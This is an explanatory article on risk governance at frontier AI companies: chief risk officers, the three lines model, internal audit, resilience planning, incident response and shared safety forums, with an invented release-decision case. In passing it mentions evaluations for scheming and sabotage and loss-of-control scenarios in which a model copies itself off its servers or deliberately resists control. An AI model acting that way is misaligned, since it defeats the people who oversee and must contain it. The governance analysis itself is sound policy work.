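# Chief risk officers and shared safety forums for frontier AI companies

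## The proposal and the corporate functions it borrows from

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Since 2022, several researchers and policy institutes have argued that these companies should copy some of the corporate functions that banks and other high-risk businesses use to manage risk.

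The proposals have three parts. Each company would appoint a senior risk officer with staff and direct access to the board. It would also build resilience capacity, meaning the staff, plans, tools and exercises needed to contain a failure and recover from it. Finally, it would join a safety forum, a standing body through which companies share risk information, agree on practices or coordinate their responses to incidents.

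Many frontier developers have a safety framework, a published policy on how the company assesses and limits severe risks from its models. A typical rule might be that if tests show a model could help a novice build a biological weapon, the company must add safeguards before releasing it. Twelve companies published frameworks after a 2024 government summit on AI in Seoul, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, compared frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that early ones also set conditions for halting development or deployment. These rules cover what a company will do about a given model, while the proposals are more about the people who have to check that the tests took place, tell the chief executive if a release is a bad idea, and take charge when a released model is doing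 harm.

The literature is young, and its main dates fit in a short list:

- December 2022: Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, posts *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022), which sketches a chief risk officer and internal auditors for AI companies. A journal version, Schuett (2023), follows.
- 2024: Ben Robinson and James Ginns of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, make a similar case in *Transforming risk governance at frontier AI companies*. The Centre returns to the subject in 2025.
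- 2025: SaferAI, a French non-profit, grades the twelve companies' safety frameworks and includes an executive risk officer among its criteria.
- 2026: Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, proposes a registry in which developers, infrastructure operators and governments file their crisis plans in advance.

Schuett writes about how one company should divide duties among its own staff, while Mengesha's scheme covers what should pass between organisations and includes no risk officer. The officer and the forum are therefore separable ideas, and evidence for one does not automatically support the other.

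### Who does what in a company that manages risk

Most of the vocabulary comes from finance and is easier to follow with an example. Suppose a developer has trained a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software, and the product team wants to release it next month.

Enterprise risk management is the practice of handling all of a company's risks together, with one list and one method for the whole firm. The simplest arrangement is instead for each department to handle its own risks, with lawyers covering liability, security staff covering theft of the model, and product managers covering unhappy customers. Managing the risks together can expose gaps between departments. Schuett describes the typical gap, in which two teams each wrongly assume that the other is taking care of a risk. In the example, everyone might believe that someone else had tested whether criminals could use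 the model to break into hospitals.

A chief risk officer is the executive who oversees how a whole company identifies, measures and limits its risks, without running the business lines that take them. In a bank, the lending department makes the loans and earns bonuses on them. The chief risk officer works out how much the loans could lose in a bad year and argues with the lenders when the total gets too high. At an AI developer, the officer would examine the product team's case for release and could object to it, without having a sales target that depends on the launch date. How much influence the objection has depends on the officer's reporting line, meaning the person or body that the officer answers to and that can hire, pay or dismiss them.

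Anthropic's proposed transparency rules would have each covered company name a corporate officer with primary responsibility for carrying out its safety framework. This role is easy to confuse with that of a chief risk officer, but it is narrower because it covers only that one policy. A chief risk officer answers for all the company's risks, including any that the framework's drafters didn't anticipate.

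The chief risk officer is usually part of a larger scheme called the three lines model ("three lines of defense" in older texts). The Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's international body, published the best-known version in 2013 and revised it in 2020. The first line is the people who do the work, take the risks and own them, which at a frontier AI company means the research and product teams. The second line is a separate group of risk and compliance staff, normally under the chief risk officer, who advise and challenge those teams. The third line is the internal auditors, who check everyone else's work.

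Internal audit here means a standing unit that tests whether controls work and reports to the board, independently of management. Its staff might check the files on the last ten releases to see whether the tests the safety framework required took place before or after launch. Schuett thinks boards need such a unit because outside directors work part-time and depend heavily on what executives choose to tell them. A later paper, *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025), recommends an in-house chief audit executive supported by outside specialists.

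Many boards delegate detailed oversight of risk to a risk committee made up of some of their directors. In the running example, the chief risk officer could bring a disputed release to this committee if the chief executive dismissed the objection. The committee would judge the dispute against the company's risk appetite, which is the amount and kind of risk the board has said it will accept. A bank's board may accept credit-card losses up to a fixed sum but no money laundering. An AI developer's board could tolerate users getting a model to tell rude jokes but refuse any release that raised the chance of a mass-casualty attack above a stated figure. That figure is much harder to set than a limit on credit-card losses, because a bank has decades of data on defaults.

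The financial crisis of 2007–2008 made the three lines model popular. Its origins are unclear, but Schuett traces the first explicit mention to around 2003, in either a report by Britain's financial regulator or an academic paper. Regulators began recommending the model in earnest only after the crisis. In a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal audit professionals in 166 countries, 75% reported that their organisation followed it. That figure somewhat overstates adoption, because the survey left out people who had never heard of the model. In a 2021 survey of 415 heads of internal audit in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, 88% reported that their organisation used it, as did 96% of those at financial institutions. In 2023, Schuett found no sign that the big technology companies or the AI research labs had adopted it, though the technology companies did have internal auditors. He also found no high-quality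 study of whether the model reduces risk in the industries that use it.

### Where the "chief resilience officer" comes from

The resilience title, by contrast, began in city government. The Rockefeller Foundation, an American charity, initially put at least $100 million into a programme to prepare 100 cities for disasters and help each hire a chief resilience officer, according to its *The Most Important Job You Haven't Heard Of (Yet)*. San Francisco hired the first in 2014. More than 100 cities have since hired one, according to the San Francisco City Administrator's *San Francisco recommits to global network of resilient cities*.

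Chief resilience officers get city departments that seldom plan together to prepare jointly for earthquakes, floods and epidemics. San Francisco's officer might talk to technology companies about data during the day and to residents about earthquake readiness in the evening. When an earthquake hit nearby Napa, he went there to help with the recovery. The job relies on persuasion, and Trellis' *More mayors are appointing chief resilience officers* compares it to a corporate sustainability chief's, who coordinates widely and may have no formal authority over anyone.

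Companies also arrived at the title through operational resilience, which is a firm's ability to keep its essential services going through a breakdown. British regulators made this a priority after a run of outages at high-street banks. HSBC responded by hiring the Bank of England's information security chief as its first head of resilience risk, as Central Banking's *HSBC hires BoE's cyber risk chief* reported. Financial firms now work with two linked ideas, which *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) treats as existing tools. A firm lists its important business services and sets an impact tolerance for each, meaning the most disruption it is prepared to allow. A bank might decide that card payments must be running again within four hours of any failure, and it then has to find out whether it can meet that limit.

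It is hard to tell how common the role has become. The BCI, a professional body for people who work in business continuity, reported in *There's a New Sheriff in Town* (2026) that 45.4% of organisations in its 2025 survey had a dedicated person running a resilience programme and reporting directly to the board. About 60% of those had created the post within the previous five years. These figures count people who do the job, whatever their title. A year earlier, the BCI reported in *The rise of resilience roles in the C-suite* (2025) that 71.4% of organisations had a board member ultimately accountable for resilience, up from 43.6% in 2023. Such a large rise in one year may partly reflect a change in who answered the survey, and the BCI's members stand to gain from the trend it describes. The upward trend still seems believable, but the exact percentages are less reliable.

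A chief risk officer mainly helps decide which risks the company accepts, while a chief resilience officer mainly prepares it for failures that happen anyway. In the running example, the risk officer argues about whether to release the flaw-finding model. The resilience officer makes sure that, if criminals do get hold of it, staff know who may switch off access at any hour and have practised doing it.

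Alam (2024), in *Now Hiring*, contrasts chief risk officers with resilience officers, drawing on his experience as a crisis-management lawyer at Morrison Foerster. In his account, chief risk officers have defined duties in regulation, finance and compliance, and they use formal instruments such as audits and risk registers (running lists of known risks). Resilience officers work across the whole business, pick up information in informal conversations, and put together teams in a crisis. He thinks resilience officers should report to the chief executive and have a staff of no more than one or two. This is one practitioner's opinion, and many companies don't separate the two roles clearly. The insurer Allianz Commercial, for example, appointed a "chief risk and resilience officer".

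Alam's version of the job, though, would fall well short of what the AI proposals recommend for a frontier developer. An officer who has two assistants, answers only to the chief executive and relies on goodwill is in a weak position to delay a launch that the chief executive favours. Such a small staff would also make it hard to keep trained people and tested tools ready for an emergency.

Published proposals for AI developers describe a risk officer and add resilience duties. None seems to use the title "chief resilience officer". Pascal's Chatbot Q&As' *GPT-4o*, a chatbot's summary of Robinson and Ginns's report, lists a central risk team under a chief risk officer and an annual resilience statement in which the company shows that its risk processes work. "Risk officer" is therefore the better short name for the post, as long as it is clear that the job includes preparing for failure.

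Ordinary companies have also begun to put people in charge of AI risk, but their job is different. A bank's AI risk officer manages risks from the bank's own use of AI, such as discrimination by a lending model or disruption to customer service if a supplier's model goes down. *The AI Resilience Gap* is about this kind of risk management. It advises financial firms to treat AI systems like any other dependency and include them in their existing resilience planning. AI can also threaten these firms from outside. In May 2026 the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Treasury warned that the cyber capabilities of frontier models already exceed those of a skilled human practitioner, and called on firms to strengthen their defences and their capacity to recover.

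In both cases the bank is trying to protect itself and its customers. At a frontier developer, the main danger is that the company's product will harm people who may never have dealt with the company. Schuett's article focuses on such harm to society far more than on lawsuits or lost reputation. He adds that the risk teams at big technology companies mostly worry about business risks. A developer could therefore have a well-staffed risk department that has hardly looked at the risks these proposals address.

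### Two meanings of "forum"

Proposals for a shared or cross-industry forum can refer to two quite different bodies. One is a club of AI developers, which already exists as the Frontier Model Forum. Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) states that the group's mission is to identify best practices and standards, support scientific progress and help firms share information.

A wider forum would also include the organisations that run AI models and those harmed when the models misbehave. Mengesha wants AI labs, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies to disclose how they would respond to specified emergencies. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) similarly calls for clear handoffs between model developers, platform providers and the businesses that deploy the models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026)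 presents shared incident reporting as a common interest of companies and nations, much as rival aircraft manufacturers pool their accident data.

A forum's membership matters because different organisations control different parts of the response to an incident. Suppose thieves copy a model, run it on rented servers and use it to attack an electricity grid. The developer knows best what the model can do, but only the cloud company can shut off the servers, and only the grid operator can disconnect its control systems. A forum limited to developers could warn its members within the hour without reaching the cloud company or the grid operator.

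The advantages of a small club are that fewer people see each secret and the members understand one another's technology. Mengesha accepts that access to sensitive technical information would have to be tiered, which amounts to keeping a smaller group inside the larger one.

Who should take part also depends on the purpose of the exchange. Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Info Sharing Incident Reporting Incident Response* (2026) argues that information sharing, incident reporting and incident response are separate tools, and warns that a mechanism built to do all three may be too broad to act on or too narrow for meaningful oversight. Firms can warn each other about a new attack, but reporting an incident for oversight requires an overseer from outside the group of developers.

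## How a chief risk officer would work inside an AI company

A forum can only circulate warnings that somebody inside a member company has noticed and reported. The chief risk officer would organise that work. Schuett's *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* gives the fullest plan for it, sorting an AI company's actual teams into the three lines.

### Which teams belong in which line

In the first line, which consists of the research and product teams, responsibility increases with rank. The lowest-ranking person responsible is the manager of a single AI product at a large technology company, or the senior researcher who leads a project at a smaller lab. One executive, usually the chief technology officer or chief scientist, has final responsibility. Schuett advises against splitting that role between two people because this would dilute responsibility.

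The managers who own a risk work out what harm a model could do and how likely it is, then reduce the risk, perhaps by retraining the model or by letting customers use it only through the company's own servers. They also report the results to the board.

The second line usually includes the company's lawyers as well as the chief risk officer's team. They draft policies, run training, advise on tests, and object when the company's precautions don't work. Schuett suggests tracking figures such as the number of incidents or the share of staff with the right training. These figures are easy to collect, but a company could train every employee and still release a dangerous model.

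Although safety researchers know most about what can go wrong, Schuett thinks companies should probably avoid putting them in the second line. He observes that safety, ethics and policy teams rarely regard risk management as their responsibility. Another problem is that safety researchers often build the safeguards, so they would end up judging their own work.

Internal auditors form the third line. Besides checking whether staff followed the rules, they could look for loopholes in a policy before somebody uses them, or hire outside experts to attack a model. Schuett (2023) explains in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that the risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, while the head of audit tells it how far to trust those figures.

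Schuett wanted large technology companies to have their existing risk and audit teams also cover harm to society. Most smaller labs had neither kind of team and would have had to create them. Chief risk officers were still rare in 2025. *Risk Governance* (2025), the Future of Life Institute's scorecard of five developers, gave only Anthropic any marks for having an executive risk officer with sufficient resources.

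*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) separates advising from deciding more strictly than Schuett does. In this framework, every risk has an owner among the senior managers, who decide what to do about it under written rules for approving or stopping a project. The chief risk officer is accountable for the process, including whether the company looks for risks properly and keeps its list of them current. The officer does not own risks or make release decisions, because an executive who has promised customers a model by June is badly placed to judge whether it is safe to release by then.

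A central risk team supports the officer and prepares information for the executives and the board. Campos and colleagues expect some bad news to be lost on its way up, because staff at each level have reasons to pass on good results. Top managers may therefore see only a small part of the information they need. *Corporate governance for frontier AI labs* also notes that the senior managers of a large company cannot know everything that happens there. Campos and colleagues add public disclosure of risks and incidents to the formal structure, along with a culture in which staff can report problems without fear.

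The Centre for Long-Term Resilience has reduced its own advice to seven minimum components:

- an owner for each risk
- a board sub-committee for risk
- a second line that challenges the first
- external audit
- a central risk function
- an executive risk officer
- a system for tracking risks

This list closely matches the scheme of Campos and colleagues, but the match adds little independent support because both groups borrow from the same corporate practice. According to the summary by Pascal's Chatbot Q&As, the Centre's 2024 report by Robinson and Ginns also recommended internal audit, a written statement of risk appetite and a "speak up" channel. Reports through the channel would go to independent reviewers and be visible to the board.

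The industry's own guidance gives companies more discretion. In *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, the Frontier Model Forum asks companies to specify their internal and external oversight mechanisms "as appropriate".

### What gives the office force

A company could adopt all of these components and still ignore its risk officer. Much depends on whom the officer reports to. Schuett gives the officer two reporting lines, one to the chief executive and one to the board's risk committee. The first gets the officer into the meetings where launches are planned. The second is for disagreements, and is useful only if the officer can speak to the committee without the chief executive present. Pay matters too, and the IIF, a financial industry association, wants financial institutions to align it with their attitude to risk. Tying a risk officer's bonus to launch dates would do the opposite.

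The officer also needs access to unreleased models and test results. Schuett repeats a criticism, made in research on banks, that second-line staff may not realise they see only what the first line chooses to show them. At an AI developer, that might be a slide with an average score. An officer who gets only the slide cannot tell whether the team ran the test five times and reported the best result. To find out, the officer's staff need the full logs, the model itself and the right to order a new test.

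In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez and colleagues sort the information auditors need into four kinds, and a risk officer could use the same categories. Structural information covers organisation charts and policies. Procedural information covers the instructions and system documents that put the policies into practice. These two kinds let a reviewer judge whether the rules are sensible on paper, but checking whether people follow them requires operational information, such as interviews and incident records. Technical information, which includes logs, test results and the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), is the most revealing kind and the most dangerous to leak.

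A risk officer can do most of the job through test logs and monitored sessions with the model, without copying the weights. This matters because a company can fairly object that each additional person with access to the weights increases the risk of theft. Gomez and colleagues describe how OpenAI gave roughly this kind of access to Apollo Research, an independent testing group, which had a limited time to examine the internal reasoning of the o3 and o4-mini models for signs of scheming. A developer that can arrange this for an outside group should be able to arrange it for its own risk staff.

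The budget determines whether the officer can use that access. The Future of Life Institute asks for "sufficient resources" in its criterion but gives no figure. One practical check would be whether the risk team could rerun a dangerous-capability test over a weekend with its own engineers and share of computing power. If it has to borrow both from the product team, the product team controls when the test is run.

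Whether the officer should be able to veto a launch is a harder question. Campos and colleagues' separation of roles is a reason against it, because an officer with a veto would be making release decisions, and somebody else would have to challenge them. Product managers may also worry less about danger if they expect the officer to catch it. But a chief executive can easily ignore advice a few days before a launch. A reasonable middle course is to let the officer delay a launch until the board's risk committee has met. This would take a few days and leave the decision with the people accountable for it.

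The risk officer's power to delay means little if the chief executive can fire the officer for using it. Gomez and colleagues describe how in-house auditors stay independent: they report directly to the board and work separately from the product and safety teams, and their pay does not depend on development or deployment. Under a similar arrangement for the risk officer, the board would have to approve any appointment, pay change or dismissal, and hear the officer's side before a dismissal took effect. Even then, the chief executive could stop inviting the officer to meetings.

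Chief executives should probably be able to override the risk officer, since somebody has to weigh the risk against the company's other goals. But the chief executive should give written reasons, and the risk committee should receive them before the launch, while it can still reverse the decision.

The board's last resort is to replace the chief executive, but that is disruptive. OpenAI's directors fired Sam Altman in 2023, reportedly because they felt he had withheld information from them, and some of them had to resign after an outcry. Schuett thinks it is hard to tell whether internal auditors would have changed anything. But the case does suggest that a board needs smaller powers it can use early, such as stopping a single launch.

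### An invented release decision

Campos and colleagues describe a process in which a company first sets a risk tolerance, such as a chance of no more than 10% a year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. The company then picks a measurable sign of danger, called a key risk indicator, and a measurable sign of how well its safeguards work, called a key control indicator. It sets thresholds for the two in pairs, so that if the risk indicator passes a certain level, the control indicator must reach a matching one. Fixing any two of the tolerance, the risk threshold and the control threshold determines the third. A company that wants to release a more dangerous model at the same tolerance therefore needs better safeguards.

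In a hypothetical case, a developer plans to release the flaw-finding model from the earlier example on a Tuesday. The developer's safety framework includes a test of 50 hacking tasks. If a model solves more than 20, its safeguards may let through at most 10 of every 1,000 malicious requests. The chief executive may grant exceptions, and the chief risk officer may delay a launch until the board's risk committee has met.

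1. Thursday: The testing team reports that the model solved 23 tasks. The safeguards let through 40 of 1,000 malicious requests, which is four times the limit.
2. Friday: The head of product, who owns the risk, proposes to launch on time and fix the safeguards within three weeks. He also argues that three of the 23 tasks were faulty. Without them the score would be 20, and the limit on malicious requests would not apply.
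3. Saturday: The risk officer's staff read the logs and rerun the three tasks. They find that one was faulty and two were sound, so the score is 22 and the limit applies. The officer recommends postponing the general launch and offering the model to a few trusted security firms in the meantime.
4. Sunday: The chief executive hears both sides and agrees with the head of product, because a rival is about to launch and three weeks seems short. She puts her reasons in writing. The risk officer holds the launch and refers it to the committee.
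5. Monday: The committee reads a two-page memo from the risk officer, the head of product's reply and the chief executive's reasons. It compares the shortfall with the board's risk appetite and approves only the limited release. The general launch has to wait until the safeguards meet the limit.
6. Six months later: Internal auditors check whether anyone moved the thresholds after seeing the results, whether only the trusted firms got early access, and whether the safeguards met the limit before the general launch. They also check the risk officer's own work, including the decision to discard one task.

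The risk officer decides very little here. The chief executive and the committee make the choices, but to do so they need to know that the model scored 22 and that its safeguards let through four times the acceptable number of malicious requests.

Campos and colleagues would not allow the chief executive's exception. Under their rule, if the safeguards cannot reach the required level, development stops until they can. That would have settled Sunday's argument but made Friday's more important. Schuett points out that a pause is so expensive that the people involved have strong incentives to conclude that the safeguards are adequate. Getting three tasks struck from a test is much easier than getting an exception to a strict rule, so a company with such a rule still needs somebody independent to check the measurements.

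Now suppose the risk officer reports to the head of product and the company is otherwise the same. On Saturday the officer's staff again find that only one task was faulty, but they now report this to the man who wanted to drop all three. He decides that the other two are also doubtful and records a score of 20. On Sunday the chief executive reads that the model has passed and approves the launch. The risk committee reads the same thing seven weeks later, at its regular meeting. In the meantime, the safeguards let through four times as many malicious requests as the framework allows for a model this capable.

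This can happen without anyone lying. The auditors might eventually find the discarded tasks in the logs, but probably not soon. Gomez and colleagues treat a yearly audit as the norm for high-risk areas and cite a pace of roughly one major model release every 110 days, so up to three newer models could be out before anyone looked. They also describe a faster review, lasting six to eight weeks, for cases such as a launch that goes ahead without the required safety sign-offs. Here every sign-off is in place, so nothing would trigger that review.

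The risk officer could still bypass the head of product. Schuett suggests that internal auditors could act as a trusted contact for whistleblowers, partly because they already work inside the company and can handle secret information. But while telling the committee about a disputed score is routine for an officer who reports to the board, it amounts to accusing the boss for one who works for the head of product, and many people wouldn't do that over two doubtful test questions.

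### What existing executives already cover

Frontier developers already employ senior people who deal with parts of this problem. The table shows what each would contribute to the hypothetical decision, and where a risk officer would fill a gap or repeat their work.

| Function | Part in the release decision | What it leaves uncovered | Where a risk officer might duplicate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security chief | Checks that thieves cannot steal the model | Harm by customers with legitimate access | Tracking cyber threats |
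| General counsel | Advises whether the launch breaks the law or invites lawsuits | Launches that are lawful but dangerous | Reviewing launches and public risk statements |
| Compliance chief | Checks that the required tests and approvals exist | Whether the tests were any good | Enforcing the safety framework |
| Head of safety research | Tests the model and improves its safeguards | An independent view of the team's own work | Judging how dangerous the model is |
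| Internal audit | Reviews the decision afterwards | Objecting before the launch | Reporting to the board on risk |

All five could do their jobs well and the launch could still go ahead with weak safeguards. The weights would be secure, the launch would be legal and the paperwork would be complete. The safety researchers would be improving the filter, and the auditors would have a review planned for the autumn. But no executive would have the job of putting these findings together before the launch and telling the chief executive to wait.

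In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, Schuett considers whether gaps like this are rare in practice, or whether companies have already dealt with the serious ones. He points to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of failures that includes moderate and severe cases. He finds it plausible that at least some of them happened because no team was properly covering the risk, but concedes that there seems to be no public data on the question.

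The head of safety research is the most plausible alternative to a new officer, because he or she already understands the models and a small company may not want another executive. But the head of safety research also runs the team that builds the safeguards, which may have promised to have them ready by launch day. The company could avoid this conflict by moving a senior safety researcher into the risk job permanently and putting someone else in charge of the safeguards.

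Schuett warns that a separate AI risk team at a large technology company could blur who is responsible for what. Where the danger is catastrophic, however, he would rather have two teams cover the same risk than neither. Boards can also get "assurance fatigue" when too many departments send them reports. Schuett recommends that the different reviewers use the same terms and thresholds and submit joint reports where they can. The risk officer would be well placed to coordinate this, as long as the auditors could still report to the board separately.

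### Objections and replies

The case for a chief risk officer rests mostly on argument and on analogy with other industries. Schuett says his own article often relies on "abstract plausibility considerations". The objections also come mostly from experience in other industries, so they have the same weakness.

One objection is that another layer of review slows the company down. OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements before releasing GPT-4. Schuett thinks internal auditors would plausibly have found flaws in some of the methods, and fixing them could have taken weeks or months more. He replies that delay can be in a company's own interest, citing Google's Bard chatbot, whose mistakes in a public demonstration preceded a $100 billion fall in Alphabet's market value. The example gives his argument little support, because Bard's errors embarrassed Google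 in front of its investors, which any competent product team would want to avoid. A model that helps criminals attack a hospital mostly hurts people outside the company, so self-interest is a less reliable motive for delay when the stakes are highest.

Campos and colleagues have a better reply, which is to do most of the work before the final training run. A company can set its tolerance and thresholds early and use past trends to predict which thresholds a new model will cross. In the invented case, the developer might have known months ahead that the model would probably solve more than 20 tasks, and could have started on the safeguards then. Only the measurements and an open-ended search for surprises would have remained for the last weeks. Starting early makes delays less common, though some dangerous capabilities will still appear unexpectedly.

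Management could also capture the office. Schuett describes staying independent as a constant struggle for internal auditors, because executives find informal ways to influence them. A risk officer is more exposed, since the officer is part of management and works with the product teams every day. Schuett's remedy for audit is to add outsiders such as external auditors and independent testers. Gomez and colleagues give the example of METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models. METR relied largely on Anthropic's answers to detailed questions, so even this review depended on what the company chose to provide. Outside firms can also have conflicts of interest, especially if they sell the same company consulting or software. These measures make capture harder, but they would do little against a determined chief executive and a passive board.

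The three lines can also create a false sense of security. Schuett quotes Davies and Zhivitskaya, who studied the model in finance: "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". Product managers may relax because the risk team will check their work, and the risk team may relax because the auditors will check theirs. Good paperwork can hide the resulting gaps. Gomez and colleagues cite the 2017 data breach at the credit agency Equifax, which had risk registers and incident policies but had failed to patch known flaws that attackers then used.

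Schuett answers that such failures may come from poor implementation, and that companies should ask how to set up the model well. That is sensible advice for a company, but it makes the model's value hard to test, because defenders can blame every failure on poor implementation. The available studies don't settle whether the model works. In a survey of 37 heads of internal audit at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited business units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of units without an audit. The risk may have fallen, but a false sense of security would produce the same answers. A study of Denmark's 500 largest companies found that those that followed first-line and second-line practices more closely tended to do better financially, but it did not measure harm to outsiders.

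The last objection is that a generalist risk officer would know too little about AI to challenge the people building it. Banks have had this problem with their own second lines, which often lacked the skills to question the traders and lenders they oversaw. It could well be worse at a frontier developer, where the research staff may be among the few people who understand a new model. Schuett found few candidates with both AI and audit expertise, and suggests hiring some people from each field and training them in the other. A risk officer could build a team the same way and include experienced AI engineers. But those engineers would come from the same small community as the researchers they challenge, and some would hope to return to research later, so the team may be easier to capture than one with less technical knowledge.

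An experienced bank risk officer would also have no established set of rules to follow. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) describes existing risk management standards as abstract, slow to change and not designed for frontier AI. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds no stable consensus yet on how to manage frontier AI risks, although *Three lines of defense* had assumed that companies could adapt best practice from elsewhere. The first risk officers at frontier developers would have to work out many of the methods themselves, with help from the researchers whose work they were supposed to challenge.

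## Resilience capacity and the case for a shared forum

Even a company with a good risk officer and an attentive board will sometimes release a model that turns out to be dangerous, and somebody then has to limit the harm. Mengesha argues that safety frameworks include little planning for this. They commit companies to tests, thresholds and safeguards on the implicit assumption that these will work. He thinks even prevention that is around 99% reliable would be unlikely to contain every failure in a system as complicated as AI and the society that uses it.

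Mengesha still considers prevention the best investment against the worst outcomes. But he argues that extra effort would now do the most good if it went to preparing a response, because so few people have worked on that.

Mengesha credits the frameworks with clear internal triggers and named decision-makers. But he objects that each one covers a single company and sorts dangers into separate categories, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, while a real failure might not fit any of them. For example, a model might copy itself out of the company's servers but be unable to improve itself, leaving everyone unsure how serious the situation was. Or months of conversation with a chatbot might damage the mental health of a vulnerable group of users. Mengesha finds no explicit triggers or response plans for such cases, and the developer, the cloud company and the government might first discuss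 them seriously in the middle of the crisis.

Supporters of safety frameworks also describe them mainly as a way to prevent emergencies and detect them early. Chinese law divides emergency management into four phases: prevention, monitoring for warning signs, rescue, and rebuilding. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) argues that China should require safety frameworks, and it matches the core of a framework to the first two phases only. The paper compares its focus to fire-resistant building codes more than to fire escapes.

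Response does receive some attention. Zhang and colleagues list contingency planning for emergencies as a key element of a safety framework, along with capability thresholds, planned safeguards and commitments to test.

Governments have not filled the gap. The Future Society, a policy non-profit, points out that California, New York and the European Union now require companies to report AI incidents, but that the United States has no federal plan for what to do next. In *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, Whittaker reports the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's September 2025 conclusion that the British government lacked the powers to intervene in an AI crisis.

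### What a developer would need to have ready

Most of the detailed work on AI emergencies dates from 2025 and 2026, and much of it concerns AI systems operating outside anyone's control. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) argues for comprehensive emergency protocols. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) divides incident handling into detection, verification, response and recovery. These stages closely follow standard practice in computer security, so they should also suit thefts and misuse.

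Suppose the flaw-finding model from the earlier example is on general release, and on a Saturday night several hospitals report that criminals are using it to break into their systems.

During an incident, the company needs one named person to direct the response, with deputies so that someone is always on duty. This arrangement is called incident command, a term from the fire service. The commander works from a playbook, a set of decisions the company has thought through in advance. *AI Security Priorities* finds that existing incident response models do not fit the particular risks of frontier AI. It calls for playbooks on when to stop customers from retraining a model, when to revoke their access and when to go back to an earlier version.

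The commander also needs written authority to withdraw the model without first reaching the chief executive. Google temporarily stopped Gemini from generating images of people in February 2024 after a problem with its output, as Zhang and colleagues note, but that switched off only one feature. Withdrawing a whole model could interrupt work at thousands of businesses, including some hospitals, so the company should have a safe older version ready to replace it. If the company has published the weights, or thieves have copied them, cutting off its own customers will not stop the attacks.

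Gruetzemacher separates containment, which stops an incident from continuing, from neutralisation, which removes its cause. If the company restores service after containment alone, the incident can start again. For accidents, such as a group of AI agents competing for computing power faster than people can follow, he suggests automatic circuit-breakers like those that halt trading on a stock exchange. An AI system that deliberately resists control would adapt to a fixed response, so he proposes a planned series of increasingly drastic steps. A developer could carry out the mildest steps itself, such as isolating particular machines, but shutting down networks or power stations would be up to governments.

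Contact lists take time to build. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) cites research by Chatham House, a British policy institute, on the 2007–2008 financial crisis, the WannaCry ransomware attack and Covid. In each case, people built the necessary networks during the crisis. The paper therefore advises governments to choose a lead institution for each type of AI crisis in advance and check which contacts with AI labs, suppliers and allied regulators already exist. A developer could do the same with cloud companies, major customers and outside experts it has already vetted.

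There may be very little time to find the right person. California's law allows 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) proposes the same limit, after which a government agency could coordinate emergency containment.

Tabletop exercises test whether these measures work. Participants talk through an invented emergency and make the decisions they would make in a real one. *AI Security Priorities* suggests exercises in which a developer and the businesses that use its model respond to scenarios such as theft of the model or tampering with its training. Companies could base the scenarios on their own safety analyses. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), which applies a method for tracing how failures of control lead to harm, recommends sharing the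 resulting loss scenarios with government bodies for use in exercises and response plans.

A recovery plan covers what happens after the attacks stop. It might set out what evidence the company needs before it restores the model and which customers get access first. Zhang and colleagues recommend a blameless postmortem, an investigation that looks for failures without punishing the people involved, because those closest to the incident will then speak more honestly. The company would use the findings to change its safeguards and write the next exercise.

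The annual resilience statement would let outsiders check on these preparations. The summary by Pascal's Chatbot Q&As lists it both as advice to companies and as a possible legal duty. Britain had earlier planned to require resilience statements from large companies in general, but the rules never took effect. They would have required directors to look beyond the usual 12-month forecast of whether the company could keep trading and to consider "known and unknown" risks, according to Board Agenda's *Government reveals resilience disclosure rules* (2023).

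A useful statement from a frontier developer would include measurements. It could report how many minutes staff took to cut off access in the last unannounced drill, which outside organisations took part, and which faults from the previous year remain unfixed. A statement that confirmed only that a plan exists would be easy to write but would give the reader almost no information.

### Why companies would spend too little

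Keeping trained people on standby for an emergency is expensive, and in a year without one they seem to achieve nothing. Mengesha describes their work as a public good, which benefits many organisations while only a few pay for it. He adds that companies like to keep their plans vague, because a published trigger limits what managers can do later and weakens their company's position with regulators and competitors. A trigger that goes off too easily also damages trust in the system.

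In a small example of the basic problem, four developers can each spend 3 on standby capacity. Each one that does gives all four, itself included, a benefit of 1, because containing a crisis at one company spares the whole industry some lawsuits and hasty new laws. The table shows one developer's result, depending on how many of the others spend.

| Others that spend | Result if this developer spends | Result if it does not |
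|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 − 3 = −2 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 − 3 = −1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 − 3 = 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 − 3 = 1 | 3 |

In every row, the developer is better off by 2 if it keeps its money. If all four reason this way, nobody spends and each ends up with 0, although each could have had 1.

Now suppose they draft a pact that collapses if anyone stays out. A developer that refuses to sign gets 0, since it can no longer benefit from the others' spending. If it signs and spends, it gains 1 when the other three keep their word and loses 2 when they all default. With *p* as the chance that they keep their word, its average result is:

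*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × (−2) = 3*p* − 2

This is positive only if *p* is more than two thirds. At a 50% chance, a developer that joins loses 0.5 on average, and at 80% it gains 0.4.

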